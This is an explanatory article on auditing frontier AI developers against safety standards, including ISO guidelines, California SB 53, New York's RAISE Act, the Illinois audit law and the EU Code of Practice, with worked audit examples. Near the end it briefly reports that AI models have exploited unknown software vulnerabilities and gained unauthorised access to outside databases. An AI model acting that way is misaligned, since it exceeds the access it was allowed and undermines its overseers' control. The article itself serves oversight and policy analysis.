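# Auditing an organisation's safety practices against an external standard, clause by clause

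## What it means to audit an organisation against a standard

A safety audit checks whether an organisation does what a written standard requires. Auditors from inside or outside the organisation gather evidence, compare it with the standard one requirement at a time, and report what they find. Auditors do this in finance, aviation and nuclear power, and companies that develop advanced AI have begun to invite audits too.

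An invented example shows all the parts of an audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sketches a requirement that an AI developer keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model, and breaks it into five points that a reviewer can answer with yes or no. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.) One point is a quarterly review of the threat model, the developer's account of how its system could cause harm. Suppose a reviewer asks for the minutes of the last four quarterly reviews and the developer produces three. The manager in charge recalls in an interview that the team skipped the fourth during a product launch. The reviewer records that the developer does not meet this point, and attaches the minutes and a note of the interview.

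The requirement about the safety case is a clause, which is one numbered requirement of a standard. A standard is a written set of requirements established by someone other than the auditors. The point about quarterly reviews is a criterion, meaning a statement specific enough to check. The minutes and the interview are evidence, and the reviewer's judgment on the criterion is a finding. Because the judgment is negative, the finding is a nonconformity. Auditors usually grade nonconformities by seriousness, often as minor, major or critical. They would probably grade one skipped review out of four near the bottom of that scale, and four skipped reviews higher.

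*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, is the reference text for most of this vocabulary. Under ISO's definitions, information counts as audit evidence only if it bears on the criteria and someone can verify it. Dated minutes pass both tests, while a manager's remark that the team takes threats seriously passes neither. Usage varies slightly between sources. ISO calls the whole set of requirements "audit criteria" and reserves "compliance" for legal requirements. Homewood and colleagues use "compliance review" when the standard is voluntary and "compliance audit" when it is a legal duty.

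### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose AI system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of an existing one, for example by training it further or giving it new tools. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify. As the best systems improve, a developer that stops improving its models drops out of the category within about a year.

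A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. These risks usually include chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. By May 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to having a third party review their compliance.

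A company's own framework can serve as the standard in an audit, as long as the auditors did not write it. ISO's guidelines list an organisation's own policies as possible audit criteria, alongside laws and published management standards.

### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

A company can audit itself, a customer can audit it, or an independent body can. Auditors call these first-party, second-party and third-party audits.

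In a self-assessment, an internal team that knows the company can fix problems before the external review, which makes that review cheaper. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's favourable assessment of itself. Homewood and colleagues therefore treat internal and third-party reviews as complements.

Customers who do their own audits have a direct interest in the truth, but each has to repeat the work, and few know enough about AI safety to do it well. Brundage and colleagues expect that businesses and government agencies could instead rely on one shared, independent assessment. Third-party auditors include private firms and, in ISO's definition, government agencies. A private firm may still take its fee from the company it audits, so its third-party status does not guarantee independent judgment.

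When a third-party auditor concludes that an organisation meets a standard, it may issue a certificate, such as the one Anthropic holds for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Accreditation is a separate check on the auditor, in which a supervising body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines the certifying firm and vouches for its competence and impartiality. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI.

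### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a company does what its safety framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to keep the risk acceptable. Manufacturers make a similar distinction, since a part can match its drawing exactly and still be unfit for use.

Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, that senior managers will sign off the results before release, and that the company "may" consult outside experts. The developer gives its new model a short multiple-choice quiz, the managers sign off the results, and nobody consults outside experts. The records are complete. A compliance review would find no nonconformity, because a quiz is a test and "may" creates no obligation. An adequacy review would assess whether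 a quiz can show that a model can coach a novice through laboratory work. The company would fail this review, because a quiz very likely can't show that.

Real frameworks contain wording this loose. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic text under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They also quote Google DeepMind's statement that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". They recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones that state when the company must call in experts. They warn that without this precision, a review can become box-ticking.

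Letting a company write its own standard also creates an incentive problem, because the company can improve its audit result either by behaving better or by promising less. A strict standard can even count against the company that wrote it, since a cautious developer that misses one of its own tight deadlines receives a nonconformity even though the actual risk stays low.

Compliance reviews are worth doing mainly because reviewers can use records and interviews to determine whether an organisation meets a standard, without first settling how much risk society ought to accept. People also tend to behave differently when they know someone will check. Homewood and colleagues cite research outside AI in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit. A review may also find that a developer has broken its own published promises, which reveals something about the developer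 that studying the promises alone would not.

Brundage and colleagues propose an audit that goes beyond compliance. Auditors would verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Because the company did not write the industry's best practice, using it as a criterion means the audit also partly addresses adequacy.

### Auditing the organisation and testing the model

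Testing a model shows what it can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. An auditor of the organisation examines what the company does with the results: who reads them, who has the power to stop a release, and whether anyone has ever used that power. Surveying the field as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that third parties mainly assessed the capabilities and, increasingly, the tendencies of models, and paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk.

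A sound test of a model can still give people the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a partial or simplified view of it, and describe four ways it happens.

- **The tester sees the wrong model.** A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A tester can show that the flagship is under good control and never meet the riskier system next door.
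- **The settings change.** A model's behaviour depends on the filters, instructions and tools around it. If the company loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the test, the result may no longer describe the product.
- **Safe parts make an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help to cause harm once software strings together many of its actions over a long task. The reverse also happens, and strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk.
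- **The weak point is elsewhere.** A company may guard its public service well and leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on poorly protected machines. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the tester examined.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and governance. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power can point to a large training run or an internal system that nobody mentioned. Auditors examine governance partly to judge how far to trust the other evidence, since a test report is more credible if its author could have delivered bad news without penalty.

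The argument is based on how AI companies work, not on a count of tests that misled anyone. Several of the paper's many authors also work at METR and Apollo Research, organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger role for outside reviewers. Even so, the four errors seem plausible, and anyone who knows a developer's products can check whether the conditions for them exist. Model tests are still necessary, because an auditor who reads only policies cannot tell whether a filter works. Brundage and colleagues concede that judging the company as a whole is hard in practice, and how much confidence an audit deserves (its assurance level) depends heavily on what the auditors could see.

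### The course of an audit

The auditors and whoever commissioned them first agree on the audit's scope, meaning which parts of the company, which models and which period it will cover. The auditors then settle the criteria by working through the clauses of the standard. Under ISO's guidelines, they contact the organisation, confirm that the audit is feasible, read documents and draw up a plan before holding an opening meeting. Next they collect and verify evidence and compare it with each criterion to produce findings. The company then has a chance to reply. In the invented case, it might find the missing minutes in the wrong folder, and the auditors would withdraw the nonconformity. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions, and the 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines called for auditors to report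 any unresolved differences of opinion. The auditors then weigh all the findings together, reach a verdict, and present it at a closing meeting and in a written report. The company is responsible for correcting the problems they found. It might hold the skipped review late and make one person responsible for scheduling the next, and for a more serious failing it might delay a release until it has fixed the problem. In the follow-up, the auditors check whether the company made the corrections and whether they worked.

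### Who does what in a review team

ISO calls the party that requests an audit the audit client. This may be a regulator, a customer or the company itself. The organisation being audited is the auditee. An audit team may have only one auditor, but if there are several, one leads. Technical experts supply knowledge that the auditors lack, but do not audit. For example, a virologist can explain whether a laboratory test is realistic, and an auditor then decides what that means for the criterion. Observers accompany the team but neither audit nor provide expertise. Homewood and colleagues recommend that the company have a single liaison to handle communication with the reviewers, and that reviewers and staff hold an early session to agree on what each expects of the other.

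Finding people for the audit team is harder than naming the roles. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could review a frontier developer. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements. Four of their five criteria appear below, and the omitted one is public reputation.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management expertise | Compliance review expertise | Handling of sensitive information |
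|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. Most auditors do not know frontier AI, and frontier AI experts have not run this sort of audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing them, for instance by having an accounting firm hire an evaluation firm as its subcontractor. Staff at the audited company may then not know which firm is responsible for what, and it can become unclear who is accountable for the result. Brundage and colleagues deal with this by having a lead auditor coordinate the specialists, in security or biosafety for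 example, and take responsibility for the audit.

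## The standards AI developers are measured against

By late 2026, anyone auditing a frontier developer could work from seven public texts. Three are voluntary, three are US state laws, and one is a European code of practice backed by a law. Five of the seven call for the developer to have its own safety framework, so auditors will spend much of their time comparing a company's practices with a document the company wrote.

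### The voluntary texts

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, arranged by the British and South Korean governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, and no outside body is responsible for checking whether they keep to them. A company that breaks the commitments risks only damage to its reputation.

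ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, suits a clause-by-clause audit because it has numbered requirements for running an AI management system. These include assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, auditing internally and correcting problems. An organisation can seek a certificate from an outside firm. The requirements concern process, so an organisation must have a way of assessing risk, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A bank that uses a chatbot and a company that trains frontier models can hold the same certificate, and the heaviest penalty under the standard is losing it.

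The newest voluntary text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that no court could enforce it. Developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether they work, while an independent board committee oversees the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the Accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but her objection is sound, because an auditor cannot test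 whether an assessment was independent without a definition of independence.

### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence. The working group he set up produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose motto was "trust but verify". The bill that followed, SB 53, passed without an audit requirement. It also left out several of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

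SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

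An auditor could check some clauses without reading the company's framework. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

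The law's central clause requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of third-party assessors, and risks from models the company uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or prescribe the mitigations. Similarly, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) interprets the clause as requiring the company to describe its policy on third-party assessors, but not to commission an audit.

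Only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's heaviest duties. Because the law provides for no auditor, the Attorney General will mostly learn of breaches from published documents, incident reports and employees. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, and this protection may matter more than the fine.

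New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as sharing a core template with California's law. The differences are small. Latham & Watkins lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a registration that developers renew every two years.

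The earlier version of the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in 2025, would have gone further by requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted this requirement with approval in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). An auditor applying that clause would have had to judge the risk itself, regardless of the company's framework. A separate proposal, whose text the New York State Senate has published, would add a yearly third-party report on whether a developer complies with its framework.

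### The Illinois audit

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of it follows California's template, with New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties. The new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

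Lawyers disagree about what the Act's audit covers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which quotes the statute, says the auditor checks compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. Latham & Watkins and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) both describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. On DLA Piper's narrower reading, an auditor would probably examine the incident-handling procedures in the company's framework, but might not check whether each incident report reached the state within 72 hours.

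**The auditor.** The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The Act does not set up a licence or a professional board for auditors, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects to this gap. California lawmakers have since passed bills on standards for auditors and a public registry.

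The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on company premises, make no copies and limit note-taking. Those rules could make it hard to re-examine the evidence behind a finding later.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has *substantially* complied, explain each material deviation, and recommend how to do better. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to implement the requirements and given them real power to do so. The report must describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, list the staff who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor.

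Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. According to DLA Piper, Latham & Watkins, and Levi and colleagues, the redacted report also goes to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says instead that they receive a copy on request. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives the state an explicit right to the unredacted version, but the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

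This is a compliance review with an unusually strong focus on governance. None of these law firms says the auditor must decide whether a company's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough. The words "substantially" and "material" also give the auditor a lot of discretion. If a company promised to test every release and skipped one minor update, one competent auditor could call that a material deviation and another could leave it out of the report.

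A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. How much the first audits reveal will depend heavily on what developers choose to redact.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would separate compliance from adequacy in law. It would impose minimum requirements and a yearly independent compliance audit on large developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Representative Trahan. Under the bill's text, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the frameworks and governance of "very large" developers are adequate. According to an online commentary, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would also override state law on three specific functions, which could affect the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

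### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union's AI Act has extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that offer such models in the EU must assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

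The Act leaves the details to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote at the European Commission's invitation. The Commission published it in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

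Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Because the Commission can also evaluate a model and stop its sale, it is in a much stronger position than California's attorney general, who has a redacted report.

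The chapter is more detailed than the American laws, but it still leaves the crucial numbers to the developer. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, illustrates this. It is a sample of what a developer might adopt, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. The hypothetical developer always analyses four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which is not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. For each risk, it defines capability tiers, including at least one beyond its models' current abilities, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

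An auditor could check most of that from dated records, but not the tiers. METR's example places a model in a dangerous cyber tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this definition and that developers may choose another. It also warns that its suggested safeguards may not be enough for the tier.

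The Code sometimes sets demanding requirements that are hard to define precisely. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code describes as at the forefront of research and practice and *beyond* best practice. A reviewer would need to know the whole field to judge whether a framework meets that clause, and the right answer could change within months.

### A standard the company helps to write

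SB 53 requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets them choose where to set them, so the same conduct can violate one developer's framework and comply with another's. For example, one developer's framework might require special safeguards before it releases any model that can coach a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen, while another's requires them only for a model that can do the whole job without human help. If each developer then released a model that could coach the student, without the safeguards, the risk to the public would be the same, but California could fine only the first for breaking its framework.

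Nevertheless, SB 53 changes the first developer's position. Before 2026, it could have ignored its own threshold with little consequence beyond embarrassment. Failing to comply with one's own framework now carries a penalty under the law, so each specific promise in a framework is enforceable. Voluntary standards can become enforceable in the same way. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, and if the company commits there to following ISO/IEC 42001, or the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, the state can enforce that commitment. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the institute's framework as a voluntary baseline on which state legislators are building.

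Developers also have a stronger incentive to promise less when their commitments are legally enforceable. A developer that writes "we will test for this every quarter" takes on a legal risk that it could mostly avoid by writing "we expect to test for this regularly".

In Europe, the AI Act requires the second developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever its framework says, so the Commission could conclude that the threshold was too high. The Illinois auditor has no comparable instruction.

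### When the framework changes between audits

AI developers can change the standards they write for themselves. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite that relies on published Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The new version also dropped a central promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

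Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor reviewed the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic had continued to develop a model without adequate safeguards in both January and March, with a rival close behind. This would have been a serious nonconformity in January but would have met the standard in March, at least on the pledge to pause, even though the danger was the same.

An auditor's work in handling changes to a standard is mostly clerical. The auditor has to establish which version applied on the date of each decision, judge the decision by that version, and record any change that weakened the standard during the period. Otherwise a company could pass every yearly audit while weakening its commitments. Anthropic's change partly helped auditors, since Roadmaps and Risk Reports give outsiders more documents to compare with the company's conduct, but reporting a risk does not oblige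 the company to stop.

State law slows this kind of revision only slightly. California and Illinois require a developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California's SB 53 does not require the company to get approval or to give a good justification. Publication does let auditors, journalists and the company's own staff compare the two versions and object if they think the new one is weaker.

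### Whether the design makes sense

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to implement SB 53, gives the fullest defence of the law's approach. It argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because regulating too early may entrench ineffective methods but waiting too long leaves people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose evidence about it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

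This approach has strong advantages. If a legislature had written a particular cyber test into law in 2024, the test would probably have been useless by 2026 because models improved so quickly. A company can also tailor its safeguards to the way it runs its models, which a general statute would do badly. Singer and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening its capacity for evaluation, ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Some of the writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, one to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports.

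Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks the design is too weak for a federal law. It wants agencies to have the authority to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures based on the best current industry practice. It also complains that SB 53 is hard to update. An earlier version of the bill would have given the Attorney General power to make rules, but the final text has the Department of Technology send the legislature yearly recommendations, which concern only the definitions of which models and developers the law covers.

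Both sides expect firmer rules eventually. They differ on how much harm could happen in the meantime, and on whether the present laws will produce evidence that legislators can use. The Carnegie argument is weaker on the second point. If five companies each define their thresholds differently, their reports are hard to combine or rank, and a legislator who reads all five may learn little about which practice works. Singer and colleagues themselves list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A common reporting format would help a great deal and would not require the state to decide how much risk is acceptable.

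Waiting has also become harder to defend because, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge, models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027 and will be an early test of how much SB 53 reveals. For now, SB 53 and similar laws look better suited to collecting information than to limiting risk.

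| Standard | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | How specific | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Governments and companies | Signatories | Low; companies set thresholds | No designated body | Reputation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Organisations that adopt it | High on process, none on risk level | Certification firms | Loss of certificate |
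| White House Accord (2026) | White House and companies | Signatories | Low; "independent" undefined | Outside assessors the company hires | Reputation |
| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | State legislature | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Fixed deadlines; company writes the framework | Attorney General; no audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
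| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | State legislature | As in California | As in California | State authorities; no audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; audits from 2028) | State legislature | As in California | As in California, plus detailed audit clauses | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter (2025) | Independent experts, under the AI Act | Signatories; the Act binds the rest | Detailed measures; company sets risk tiers | European Commission, since August 2026 | Under the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model |

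## Turning clauses into tests and results into a verdict

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to forecast when its models will reach dangerous levels of capability. Before auditors can check that promise, someone has to decide what would count as keeping it. Homewood and colleagues call this step operationalisation and describe three ways to handle it. Auditors can grade the promise as written, translate it into controls, or translate it into processes with maturity levels.

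### Three ways to make a framework checkable

Grading the promise as written takes the least work. The auditor checks whether the company made forecasts and records a pass or a fail, or a degree of compliance such as "partially compliant". Readers can match each result to a sentence in the framework. But one auditor might accept a single slide from a board meeting as a forecast while another wants dates and probabilities, and a company told only that it is "partially compliant" has little idea what to fix.

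Controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify risk, take more work. The company, or a firm it hires, identifies the outcome that the promise should achieve and lists controls that together ought to produce it. For the forecasting promise, these might be a named employee who owns the forecast, a quarterly update, and delivery of each update to the executives who approve large training runs. During the review, the auditor tests a random selection of the controls for each outcome and notes any deviations. Staff find controls easier to follow than a vague promise, and a failed control shows what needs repair. Finance and technology companies already use controls widely, so an AI developer can draw on existing standards and experienced people. However, someone has to design and install the controls before the review, the company may have to change them before the next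 one, and a rigid list can slow its response to a new risk.

The company also helps choose the controls, and it could choose ones it already passes. It could pass all three forecasting controls even if the named employee spent five minutes guessing a date each quarter. Auditors should therefore first check whether a company could meet every control and still break the promise.

A maturity framework grades how well a process works, usually on five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply one to the forecasting promise. At level one, a company makes few forecasts or none. At level two, it has a written process and repeats it, perhaps after each release. At level three, staff follow a full process consistently, allow for abilities that emerge unexpectedly, and build the forecasts into management decisions. At level four, the company also tracks how accurate its forecasts were, and at level five,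 its forecasters consistently match the best in the world. A company complies if it reaches the target level, which is often level three.

This method would catch the employee who guesses, but it is expensive to build and can push a company to keep refining a process when a single repair would do. Organisations seldom use maturity levels to check compliance, and none of the three packages Homewood and colleagues suggest to developers includes them. Their minimalist package grades the framework as written, and the two more demanding ones use controls. Leaving maturity levels out seems right for most clauses, since a customer or regulator mainly wants to know whether the company kept its promise. They make more sense for work like forecasting, which a company can easily do badly.

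### A European clause, worked through

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a good clause to practise on because it covers a concrete activity and many of its words need interpretation. Under it, companies that sign the Code "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests.

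The clause has two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it failed to appoint any despite starting its search early and promptly notifying the evaluators it found. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer that relies on a failed search must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

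To be adequately qualified under the clause, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, maintain proper information security, and agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. It must not store or analyse their inputs or the model's answers without their express permission.

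The auditor has to separate the duties in the clause and then decide what its vague words mean. Asking only "did outsiders test the model?" would miss most of what the clause requires.

The Code's glossary defines **independent external** as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. It gives no threshold for financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 80 per cent of its income from the developer is surely over the line and 2 per cent is probably acceptable, but auditors could set the threshold at many points in between.

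The Code doesn't define "adequate". It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating the risk, which mostly leaves open what counts as suitable. An appendix on evaluation teams is more helpful. It says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods, and its signs of expertise include a relevant PhD or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

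The Code sets no date for "early", but an auditor can work out a latest start date from its other numbers. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so a search that starts less than eight weeks before the release decision can hardly count as early. Negotiating contracts would take more time.

The clause on **promptly notifying** evaluators does not specify how many days count as prompt or what the developer must notify them about. A reasonable reading is that the developer must tell suitable candidates that it wants to work with them, soon enough for them to accept. The table below allows five business days, a choice an auditor would have to defend.

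The phrase "fail to appoint" matters most, because a developer can fail to appoint an evaluator for bad reasons. For example, it might find no takers because it offered a tiny fee or insisted on a right to edit the report. The think tank interface proposed a tighter rule in a position statement, with exemptions "only if no qualified assessor can be found within a four-week search". The Code gives a four-week search only as an example, and it does not state that qualified evaluators must be unavailable. However, readers are supposed to interpret every measure in the Code in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. An auditor could rely on that instruction to reject the excuse of a developer that turned qualified candidates away.

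Some developers will have a genuine excuse. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

| Duty | Criterion | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | An outside evaluator tested the model for every systemic risk before the release decision | Dated reports covering each risk | Reports on cyber offence only, with no exception for the other risks |
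| Independence | The evaluator does not depend on the developer and controls its own conclusions | Ownership and income records; a contract that protects the evaluator's conclusions | A contract that lets the developer edit findings |
| Expertise | The team knows the risk and has experience of testing models | Published test methods, or three years' relevant work | Software generalists running tests on biological weapons |
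| Confidentiality | The evaluator has security procedures and has agreed to protect any secrets it needs to see | Written procedures; a signed agreement | Test results on an unprotected shared drive |
| Access | The evaluator could use the version with the fewest safeguards, and any internal data its method required | Access logs; confirmation from the evaluator | Access to the public version only, with no security reason on file |
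| Time | The evaluator had at least 20 business days, or the developer recorded why less was enough | Start and end dates | Eight days and no explanation |
| Non-interference | The developer did not store or analyse test inputs or outputs without permission | Logging settings; written permission | Staff messages discussing the evaluator's prompts |
| Exception for a similar model | The developer compared the model with a valid reference model for each risk and found no material increase | Risk scenarios and benchmark scores for both models | Clearly higher scores on a relevant benchmark |
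| Exception for a failed search | The search began at least 40 business days before the release decision, the developer contacted candidates within five business days, and it turned away no qualified candidate on unreasonable terms | The public call, applications and correspondence | A qualified applicant who never got a reply |
| Allowance for uncertainty | After a failed search, the release decision took the missing tests into account | A wider safety margin, with reasons | A decision memo that never mentions the gap |

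Suppose a developer identifies four systemic risks and opens a public call for testers 45 business days before its release decision. The call takes 20 days and the contract talks take 17, which leaves eight for testing. One firm tests the least restricted version of the model for cyber offence and biological weapons. Nobody qualified applies to test for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and the release memo doesn't mention this. The developer can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model, but on the criteria above it passes on model access and fails on testing time. The lack of qualified applicants excuses the two missing tests, but the developer also fails to allow for the uncertainty they left.

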